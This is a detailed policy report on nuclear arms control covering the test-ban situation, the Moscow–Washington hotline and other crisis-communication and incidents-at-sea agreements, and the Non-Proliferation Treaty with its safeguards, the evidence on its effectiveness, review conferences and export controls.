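The long pause in nuclear testing is now less secure. Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023, saying this matched the position of the United States, which had never ratified it. Russia remains a signatory, and President Putin has said it will test only if the United States does.

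On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", citing other countries' programmes. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions. As Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, the Pentagon tests missiles, while the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear explosions. Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but neither test involved a nuclear explosion. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, spoke of "resuming testing", but within days the energy secretary said the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions.

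*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. In early 2026 the United States alleged that China had conducted a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association reports that data from the CTBT network and other civilian seismometers are inconclusive. A sufficiently small nuclear explosion could look like a conventional blast or an earthquake in such data.

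By the thirtieth anniversary of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 2026, the United States had taken no active steps that year towards an explosive test, according to Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association. He believes the White House is still considering one. A single American test could give Russia and China a reason to resume testing too. China would probably learn the most, because it has the least test data of the three.

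In 2023, Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, proposed that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments to check that no chain reaction occurs. Kimball supports the plan, which would not require the CTBT to enter into force. It would, however, admit foreign observers to some of each country's most secret sites, and resistance to such access kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty.

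## Hotlines and rules for avoiding accidents

Some nuclear agreements leave every weapon in place and change only what each side knows or how its forces behave. The best-known one set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Others require notice of missile launches or set rules for warships that meet at sea. All are meant to lower the probability of a war that neither government wants. There is fairly good evidence that the naval rules made encounters safer, but very little evidence that a hotline has ever prevented a war.

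### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev needed hours to exchange messages. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent telegrams home through Western Union, and its staff could only hope the messenger would not stop to chat on the way. Khrushchev broadcast one of his replies on Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow. Ruhl recounts these delays in *Call Me Maybe*, a study of hotlines written for Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving.

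The idea of a direct link was older than the crisis. The strategist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, had suggested one in 1958, and by the summer of 1962 both governments had included one in their proposals for general disarmament. Those proposals were making no progress. In December 1962 the United States offered to treat the link as a separate measure, and the two governments signed an agreement the following June.

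The hotline connected teleprinters in Washington and Moscow by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and the recipients decoded and translated each message. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the two countries chose text because a telephone would have made leaders depend on rapid translation and given them less time to think.

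The first hotline was fragile, and in 1965 a Finnish farmer cut its cable while ploughing. The two sides agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits, which began working in 1978. They added fax in the 1980s and email in 2008.

The hotline's first serious use came on 5 June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. A message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. Deciding what to say in reply took 48 minutes, until President Johnson approved a message at 8:47. American operators sent it at 8:57 and it arrived two minutes later, according to a note on the archived copy of *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*.

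Johnson and Kosygin exchanged about 20 messages in six days. The most useful concerned the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship that Israeli forces attacked by mistake on 8 June. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack so that the Soviets would not misread American naval movements nearby, and Kosygin passed the information to Egypt.

Two days later, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the same line to warn that the Soviet Union would take action, "including military," unless Israel stopped. Johnson made no counter-threat and replied that Israel was about to stop fighting. The leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours, and the war ended that day.

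Historians disagree about whether the hotline helped on 10 June. Ruhl cites one who thinks the exchange may have prevented a confrontation and another who thinks it made the crisis worse. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, studied the messages one by one and found only partial support for Johnson's claim that the line had eased tensions. Moscow had not used the line during the three weeks before the war, when it might have done more good.

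Speed also caused problems, because Soviet diplomats at the United Nations could not get instructions as fast as the leaders exchanged messages. On 10 June, Moscow told a KGB officer in Washington to find out how the United States would respond to Soviet intervention, but by the time he had lunch with his American contact, the answer no longer mattered.

President Nixon used the hotline during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 and the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes during the Cold War, several of them under President Reagan. But neither government has published a full list, and scholars can easily read only the messages from the 1967 episode.

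### Notices of accidents and missile launches

Leaders use the hotline when something has already gone wrong. A second group of agreements provides information earlier, usually through little-known officials. The first of these was the accidents agreement of September 1971. It requires each side to tell the other at once about an unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion, or about signs of interference with its warning systems. Each side must also announce in advance any missile test that will go beyond its territory in the other's direction.

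In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centers have translators and a dedicated link, separate from the hotline, and they handle routine notices, including most of those that arms control treaties require.

A 1988 agreement extended launch notices to every test of an intercontinental or submarine-launched missile, whatever its direction. Under the procedure described in *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), the country planning a test gives at least 24 hours' notice of the date, the launch area and the place where the warheads should land. The notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require a new one. In 1989 the two sides also agreed to give 14 days' notice of one major bomber exercise each year.

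Launch notification agreements need no inspectors because the recipient's satellites and radars will detect the launch anyway and can show whether the missile is going where the notice said. If a country launched a missile without notice, the other side could detect the violation within minutes.

The launch agreement has also outlasted most related treaties. Russia says it kept sending notices after it suspended New START in 2023, and it warned Washington before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024. Alberque and colleagues infer from the absence of complaints that both sides have kept complying since New START expired. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because compliance data are mostly confidential.

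A more ambitious plan failed. After the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share data from their warning systems. In June 2000 the two countries signed a memorandum to open a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, which 16 Americans and 19 Russians would staff around the clock. A Russian officer who saw a suspicious launch could have checked it against American sensor data.

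The centre never opened. Talks stalled in 2001 over money, taxes and legal liability, and Russia tied a related agreement on launch notices to its objections to American missile defences in Europe. The Obama administration tried again but gave up after Russia violated the INF Treaty. It is hard to say how much was lost, because the centre could have cleared up an innocent mistake, but Russian officers might not have trusted American data in a severe crisis.

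### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet forces met most often at sea and in the air above it. Between 1945 and 1960, air clashes killed more than a hundred of their aviators, according to the naval historian David Winkler, quoted by the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018). In the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going navy, and its ships began to follow American ones. Crews on both sides bumped each other's ships, aimed weapons in mock attacks and shone searchlights at the bridge of a passing ship to blind the people steering it.

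Some of these encounters ended badly. Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan as it tried to keep them away from an aircraft carrier. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making low passes over another carrier, the *Essex*, crashed into the Norwegian Sea and killed its crew. The United States had proposed talks a month before the crash. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, after another collision, and naval officers wrote most of the agreement in two nine-day sessions.

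The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in May 1972, tells captains and pilots how to behave:

- Ships must stay well clear of one another, and a ship that is watching another must not get in its way or endanger it.
- Ships must keep away from carriers that are launching or landing aircraft.
- Nobody may simulate an attack, fire objects towards a passing ship or light up its bridge.
- Aircraft may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects near them.
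- Crews announce their manoeuvres with agreed signals, and each navy publishes warnings three to five days before any activity that could endanger others.

The agreement set no specific minimum distance, so captains had to judge what was safe. The United States also insisted on leaving out encounters between submerged submarines.

The most unusual feature of the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement is an annual meeting at which officers from the two navies review the past year's incidents. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that before the first meeting, in 1973, Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel, who led the American delegation, told his staff to forget about gathering intelligence and to admit that the Russians might be right. When the airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, Weinel joked that his people had not finished searching it, and his Soviet counterpart then told others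 that Weinel was an honest man.

The meetings continued when relations worsened. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of eight violations around one American ship in the Barents Sea. Navy leaders considered postponing that year's meeting. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting was the place to complain about violations, and the US delegation went to Moscow as planned, though it declined the usual parties.

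### Why naval incidents became rarer

Incidents at sea became less common after 1972, but the counts are poor. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) repeats another writer's figure that they fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Winkler writes that they "dropped off substantially" in the first decade but gives no yearly totals. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes John Lehman, then US navy secretary, as saying in 1985 that they were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

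Other causes could explain part of the fall in incidents. The two governments signed the agreement at the summit that produced SALT I, when both wanted better relations. The United States left the Vietnam War a year later, which removed one reason for the fleets to crowd each other in Asian waters. Clashes in the air had already become much rarer in the 1960s without any rules, once American satellites could do some of the work of spy planes. New international rules for preventing collisions may also have helped, but only after they took effect in 1977.

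The 1980s provide a better test, because relations worsened and American policy brought the fleets into closer contact. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, finds that both sides still behaved professionally, with small exceptions, and that the navies' own channel changed behaviour more than ordinary diplomacy had. In 1983, for example, Soviet ships harassed American and Japanese crews searching for a Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter had shot down. The Americans complained under the agreement and the harassment stopped. Lehman said that the US Navy had also changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers after Soviet officers raised the matter.

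The worst failure came in February 1988, when two Soviet warships rammed two American ones in the Black Sea. The Americans had sailed there to challenge Soviet claims about territorial waters. The Soviet ships hit them on purpose, and rules for avoiding accidents do little to prevent intentional collisions.

### Military channels between the United States and China

The United States and China have had a leaders' hotline and a forum for discussing safety at sea since 1998. Neither helped much on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days after their plane made an emergency landing. American officials tried repeatedly to reach Chinese leaders and got no response. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said afterwards that it was "sometimes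 hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone".

Several American admirals have since proposed an Incidents at Sea agreement with China. Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, argues against it. His objection that China's navy is too small to treat as an equal is out of date, since it now has more ships than the US Navy. Two of his other objections are stronger. Much of the harassment comes from coastguard ships and fishing boats, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. Also, the Soviet Union had a global fleet and wanted the same freedom of the seas as the United States, whereas China objects to American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast.

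This difference gives China a reason to prefer ambiguity. Rules that made close encounters safer would also make American surveillance safer. If American commanders are unsure how the next encounter will go, they may keep their ships and planes farther away. The Soviet navy had less to gain from that uncertainty because its own ships spent so much time near American ones.

China accepts some measures of this kind. It has exchanged launch notices with Russia under a 2009 agreement, and it told the United States before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in 2024. But it has refused a formal launch agreement with Washington, saying it could expose military secrets. In May 2026 Alberque and colleagues were still urging Washington and Beijing to revive their working group on crisis communications. By contrast, on 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, the United States and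 Russia agreed to restore high-level military talks.

Other countries besides China have left hotlines unused. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. It had a hotline to the Pakistani military but did not call, and acknowledged the mistake two days later. There is also no known use of the Moscow–Washington line during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations to attack.

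### The evidence that hotlines prevent wars

Ruhl concludes that nobody knows how well hotlines work. The case for them rests largely on anecdotes and praise from former officials. In one story, Moscow used the hotline in December 1984 to warn that a stray missile was heading for Hamburg, but the account seems to go back to a British tabloid. Better relations could also lead governments to set up a hotline and to settle crises peacefully, even if the hotline itself did nothing.

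Ordinary communications have improved so much since 1963 that a hotline is no longer the only fast way to reach a rival, though a message on it still signals that the matter is serious. Ruhl thinks a hotline might be most valuable after a nuclear war has started, when leaders want to stop it and other links are down. The present hotline might fail then too, because its terminals are in or near the capitals, which an enemy would be most likely to hit.

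He illustrates what a sturdier line might be worth. Suppose that there is a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, that a limited war kills 1 million people and an all-out war 1 billion, and that one war in five becomes all-out. If a sturdier hotline stopped one in a thousand of those escalations, the chance of escalation would fall from 20% to 19.98%:

*0.01 × 0.0002 × 999 million ≈ 2,000 lives saved a year*

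The result depends entirely on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is invented. If a working hotline made escalation more likely by the same amount, for example by carrying a threat that a leader took badly, it would cause 2,000 deaths a year. Ruhl himself says he is unsure whether hotlines reduce or increase the risk of escalation.

He therefore gives new hotlines a low priority, since the most dangerous pairs of rivals already have them, and would first fund research into why China does not answer. He also suggests war games in which randomly chosen teams can talk to their opponents and the rest cannot. Each game would cost $25,000 to $50,000, so researchers could run many of them, but players who know that nobody will die may not behave like leaders in a real crisis.

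## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the spread of nuclear weapons

Missile limits, test bans and hotlines mostly concern countries that already have nuclear weapons, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is meant to keep other countries from getting them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many forecasters expected in the 1960s. The treaty is probably part of the reason, but comparing today's number with the best-known forecast exaggerates its effect. Several countries ended their weapons programmes because of American pressure, or before joining the treaty.

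The number of nuclear-armed countries affects expected harm because each new one adds possible wars between nuclear powers. Nine countries make 36 pairs that could fight, and twenty would make 190. Most of these pairs would have nothing to fight about, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that more nuclear states might make the world more stable. But every new arsenal brings its own risk of accidents and unauthorised use.

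### What members agree to

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text that the UN's disarmament office publishes, contains these main obligations and rights:

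- **Article I:** The five weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a country without them to make them.
- **Article II:** All other members may not make or receive nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them.
- **Article III:** Members without nuclear weapons must accept international safeguards on all their civilian nuclear material. No member may supply such material, or special equipment for producing it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply.
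- **Article IV:** Every member has an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy, and members that can share the technology should do so.
- **Article VI:** Every member must "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.
- **Article X:** A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It must say what those events are.

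The treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members made it permanent. It is almost impossible to amend, because any of the five weapon states can veto a change.

### Safeguards and Iraq's hidden programme

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the safeguards. Each country keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they measure at each plant:

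*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

The answer is rarely exactly zero, because nobody can perfectly measure material inside pipes and tanks. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which can show whether anyone has opened a container or moved material between visits.

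For two decades these checks covered little beyond what a country chose to declare. Iraq was a member from the start, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists secretly worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings there and at other sites. The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

Arms control experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first nuclear test, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS. That estimate depends on about 36 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Iraq held as fuel for research reactors. Inspectors already knew about this fuel, but Iraq began a crash effort to turn it into a bomb after invading Kuwait in 1990. Iraq's secret enrichment plants were much further from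 producing enough uranium for a bomb.

Until then inspectors had mainly checked that declared material was where it should be. Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's board confirmed that inspectors should also check that a country had no undeclared material or plants. This required new powers, which the board approved in 1997 as the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it report on much more of their nuclear industry, from uranium mines to factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take swabs that may pick up stray particles of enriched uranium.

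The protocol had an early success in South Korea. Within months of bringing it into force in 2004, the government disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000. But the protocol is voluntary. About 140 countries had accepted it when Carl Robichaud, who runs a philanthropic programme on nuclear risk, reviewed the system in the magazine Asterisk. Syria had not accepted it, and the IAEA largely missed a reactor there until Israel bombed it in 2007.

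Inspectors also cannot punish violations. The IAEA's board can report a country to the UN Security Council, as it has done with Iran, but each of the five weapon states has a veto there. Even so, CSIS points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea withdrew from the treaty before its first test.

### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Supporters of the treaty often compare that number with today's nine and credit the treaty with the difference.

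The study behind Kennedy's warning was more modest. Asterisk recounts that a month earlier, Robert McNamara had told Kennedy that eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. McNamara also said that many more could follow as costs fell. His list implied 12 nuclear powers in 1973. The actual number was six, which was as many as 19 fewer than Kennedy's figures. India and South Africa built weapons later, so half the countries on McNamara's list eventually got the bomb.

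Even a shortfall of six is a poor measure of the treaty's effect. By 1973 it had been in force for only three years, and Sweden had decided against a bomb before the treaty took effect. Forecasters also tended to assume that any country able to build the weapons would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation, but only three had the weapons then, so there was little evidence either way.

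Kennedy was also arguing for a test ban, and he meant the warning to prompt action. The United States and the Soviet Union then took several steps, including the treaty. A year after India's 1974 test, the CIA listed ten more countries that might go nuclear, yet only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so since. The CIA's list is a somewhat better comparison because the treaty was already in force, but it too described only what might happen.

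### Countries that turned back

A sounder starting point is the number of countries that showed some interest in the bomb. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 that at least explored a weapons programme. Seventeen of them launched one, though one summary of the paper gives 16, and ten acquired weapons. So 14 countries stopped at exploring, seven gave up or lost a programme before it produced a weapon, and South Africa, one of the ten, gave up finished bombs. About 160 countries never explored a programme, so the treaty had little to prevent in most member countries.

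Five well-known cases show how loosely joining the treaty and ending a programme fit together:

| | Joined the treaty | Ended its weapons-related work |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1975 | Mostly in 1976 |
| Taiwan | 1970 | 1988 |
| South Africa | 1991 | 1989–1991 |
| Argentina | 1995 | Around 1990 |
| Brazil | 1998 | Around 1990 |

South Korea began its nuclear weapons programme after the United States withdrew a division of troops in 1971. It planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. It joined the treaty while still planning the purchase, and dropped it only after the United States threatened the two countries' military alliance and South Korea's supply of civilian reactors.

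Taiwan, an early member of the treaty, started work on nuclear weapons after China's first test in 1964. The United States pressured Taiwan into stopping its plutonium work in the 1970s, but Taiwan resumed it. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, and Washington made Taiwan shut down the reactor involved.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs while outside the treaty. It decided to dismantle them in 1989, when Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending and the white minority government was preparing to negotiate with its opponents. It joined the treaty after dismantling the bombs, and IAEA inspectors then checked its account of the programme.

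Argentina and Brazil ran secret enrichment projects while military governments were in power, though historians disagree about how firmly either intended to build a bomb. Neither faced a serious outside threat. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes the admiral who was Brazil's navy minister until 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid." After civilians took over, the two countries opened their plants to each other, set up a joint inspection agency in 1991, and joined the treaty years later.

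Joining the treaty did not by itself end weapons work in any of the five. Membership still had some value in the three that joined late, because it let outsiders verify the decision to stop and made it harder to reverse.

### The statistical evidence

Researchers have also compared treaty members with non-members worldwide. Of 13 earlier studies, six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that findings vary because few countries have sought nuclear weapons and their programmes were secret, so changing the dates assigned to one or two programmes can change a result.

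A deeper problem, as with limits on missiles and warheads, is that states tend to sign treaties that match what they already want. Suppose that 80 of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and all join, while the 20 that want them stay out and start programmes. Membership would then perfectly predict which countries sought nuclear weapons, even though the treaty had changed nobody's behaviour.

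Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They treated each country in each year as a separate observation, called a country-year, and used the country's known characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty. They then matched country-years that looked very similar, except that one country had joined and the other had not, and compared the two groups.

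The estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for countries outside the treaty and 1.14% for members, or 83% lower. Members were also less likely to acquire them.

Matching can only account for characteristics that researchers can see, and governments hide their nuclear ambitions. If countries that secretly wanted the bomb tended to stay out of the treaty, the study exaggerates the treaty's effect. Historians may also have missed some members' weapons programmes, because members have more reason to conceal them, and this would exaggerate the effect too. But some governments that wanted the bomb joined to disguise their intentions or because an ally pressed them, which would make the treaty look less effective than it was.

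Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that bias from hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, though a much weaker bias could still shrink the estimated effect. The study is good evidence that the treaty reduced proliferation, but the true reduction is probably well below 83%.

### Alliances, sanctions, collusion and demand

Alliances explain some of the most important cases. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, both on McNamara's list, and they had less need for their own weapons as long as they believed it would. The Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. South Korea's programme also fits, since it began when the American commitment looked shaky. But a promise of protection is not always enough, since Britain and France built bombs despite their alliance with the United States.

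Sanctions are harder to assess. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that they seem ineffective because they work mainly by deterring countries from starting a weapons programme, which is hard to see. After the US Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, countries that depended on the United States expected to be sanctioned if they started a programme, so they didn't. The countries that went ahead were isolated regimes with little to lose, and sanctions rarely stopped them. Miller supports this with data for 1950 to 2000 and with the cases of South Korea and Taiwan. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller's dissertation, adds that sanctions can stop a programme already under way if a dependent country had underestimated the threat of sanctions, as Taiwan did.

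Reviewers for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, object that Miller neglects the Soviet role and the export controls that suppliers introduced in the same decade. Causes that began within a few years of each other are hard to separate. CNAS (2019), another Washington think tank, adds that sanctions deter only if a government believes that restraint will keep it safe from them. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later Western air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader.

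Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, give the superpowers a larger role. In their model, the United States and the Soviet Union could coerce a few stubborn countries only because most others complied willingly, and each needed the other to do its share. Both had learned from France and China that allies with their own bombs become harder to manage. As evidence, Coe and Vaynman cite how both superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the treaty or broke its rules. They conclude that the treaty system substantially reduced proliferation.

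South Africa illustrates both the reach and the limits of this cooperation. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and pressure from several governments made South Africa abandon the site, but it still went on to build nuclear bombs.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts Coe and Vaynman's account of why the superpowers cooperated. In *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017), he argues that the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and that both superpowers wanted to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other. His objection has little bearing on the effect of their cooperation.

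The simplest explanation for why so few countries have the bomb is that most never wanted it, though demand depends partly on what neighbours do. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* describes proliferation as many local prisoner's dilemmas. Two rivals would both be better off if neither had the bomb, yet each is tempted to build one and fears that the other will. Superpower threats and bribes can make building the bomb less attractive, and inspections give each rival some warning if the other tries.

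Most of these rival explanations therefore overlap with the treaty. Alliances and sanctions would have restrained some countries without it. But the United States could not have threatened South Korea as easily without a common rule to invoke, and it would have known less about other countries' programmes without inspectors. The treaty probably had the most effect on the few dozen countries, at most, that had some interest in the bomb and depended on a superpower.

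### The unequal bargain

Many governments disliked the treaty from the start because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to everyone else. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. When the UN General Assembly voted on the text in 1968, Argentina, Brazil, India and France were among the 21 countries that abstained, as the record published by the IAEA shows.

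Criticism of the treaty now centres on Article VI. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the duty to negotiate disarmament includes a duty to conclude the negotiations. No such negotiations are under way. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be complying.

The weapon states reply that Article VI sets no deadline and that they have already scrapped most of their Cold War arsenals. The United States says it has proposed talks among all five and criticises China's build-up, while China says the countries with the largest arsenals must go first. Countries without the bomb also benefit when their neighbours don't have it, which gives them a reason to stay in the treaty even if the weapon states never disarm. But that benefit doesn't rebut the complaint that the five are neglecting their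 own duty.

There is little sign that slow disarmament drives countries to build nuclear weapons. The world's arsenals kept growing for 16 years after the treaty took effect, yet countries kept joining it. The arsenals shrank quickly in the 1990s, yet India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons at the end of that decade. Resentment over slow disarmament has probably done more to weaken safeguards than to spread weapons. Brazil, for example, has refused the Additional Protocol, partly because the weapon states have not disarmed.

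### The failed review conferences

Members hold a conference about every five years to review the treaty, and by custom they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The last three conferences failed to adopt one. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant at Zaporizhzhia, which its troops were occupying.

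The 2026 conference ended on 22 May. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final draft forward for adoption. A major reason was that the United States insisted on a sentence ruling out an Iranian bomb, which Iran rejected. Iran also wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

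The record of earlier conferences gives some reason to doubt that. Inside Justice's *NPT RevCon 2005 Ends Without Consensus* (2005) lists failures in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and the treaty became permanent between the last two. Agreement has not guaranteed compliance. Members reached consensus in 1985 while Iraq was secretly working on enrichment, and again in 2000, less than three years before North Korea announced its withdrawal. No member has left since the 2015 failure. A final document doesn't change anyone's legal duties, and inspections continue without one.

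The failures are better evidence of trouble among the weapon states. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert comments, Ankit Panda calls the treaty "not broken, but bent" and mainly blames growing discord among Russia, the United States and China. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five weapon states worked together in 2026 to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, even as they accused one another of endangering the treaty.

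If Coe and Vaynman are right that the system depended on superpowers enforcing it together, this discord matters more than the missing document. The final draft in 2026 left out a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear weapons, apparently because Russia objected. In 1977, by contrast, Moscow helped Washington stop a South African nuclear test. As far as anyone knows, Russia has not helped any country build a bomb since then, but a country that started a programme today would be more likely to find a great power willing to shield it from sanctions.

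## Export controls and latent nuclear capability

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards on nuclear exports, but it does not list the equipment this covers. Supplier countries have tried to close this gap by agreeing on what to sell and on what conditions. Their controls have probably slowed several weapons programmes, but they matter less once a country can make the equipment itself. Asterisk estimates that two dozen countries have some latent capability, meaning that they could build a weapon fairly quickly but have not done so. Iran came closer to a weapon than most of them, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

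### How export controls work

National governments, rather than an international body, license nuclear exports. A company that wants to sell a controlled item abroad applies to its own government. To keep licensing decisions consistent, 48 governments belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which publishes shared guidelines. Members write the guidelines into their own laws, though the group cannot force them to. The group changes them only by consensus, so any member can block a change.

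The guidelines have two lists. The trigger list covers items made for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and enrichment equipment. Exporting any of them triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. The buyer's government must also promise not to use the item for explosives, to guard it against theft and not to resell it without the supplier's consent.

The dual-use list covers goods that also have ordinary industrial uses, such as some precision machine tools. The buyer states who will use the item and for what, and officials should refuse the sale if they see an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in a weapons programme. Members tell one another about refusals so that a buyer cannot simply place the same order in another member country.

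Dual-use goods are harder to control because so many countries can make them. Acton reports in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that about 110 states can make at least some of the dual-use components found in nuclear plants, more than twice the number of states in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Governments can also decline to develop a risky technology. For most of the time since 1976, the United States has avoided extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, partly to discourage other countries from doing it. But governments do not always consider this option. In 2012 the US nuclear regulator licensed a plant that would enrich uranium with lasers. According to Acton, nobody in government had properly assessed whether a commercial success would lead other countries to copy it. The company's own assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

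### From India's test to India's exemption

India's 1974 test showed why suppliers needed common rules. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the United States had provided heavy water to run it. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its promises.

A committee of treaty members was already drawing up a trigger list, but France had not joined the treaty and took no part. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London, and this group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its first guidelines, published in 1978, urged restraint in selling enrichment and plutonium-extraction plants. That year France backed out of a contract to build a plutonium plant for Pakistan. Pakistan turned to enrichment instead, using stolen centrifuge designs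 and parts bought abroad.

The group then did not meet for more than a decade. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had bought much of the equipment for its secret programme from Western companies, often legally, because the trigger list did not cover goods with ordinary uses. In 1992 the members added the dual-use list. They also agreed to sell trigger-list items only to the five recognised weapon states and to countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Before that, a country could import a reactor under safeguards and run a weapons programme in other facilities that were not safeguarded.

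The 1992 rule shut out India, which kept its weapons plants closed to inspectors. In September 2008, under heavy American pressure, the NSG exempted India from the rule. India promised to continue its pause in testing, sign an Additional Protocol and place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, but it could use the other eight as it wished.

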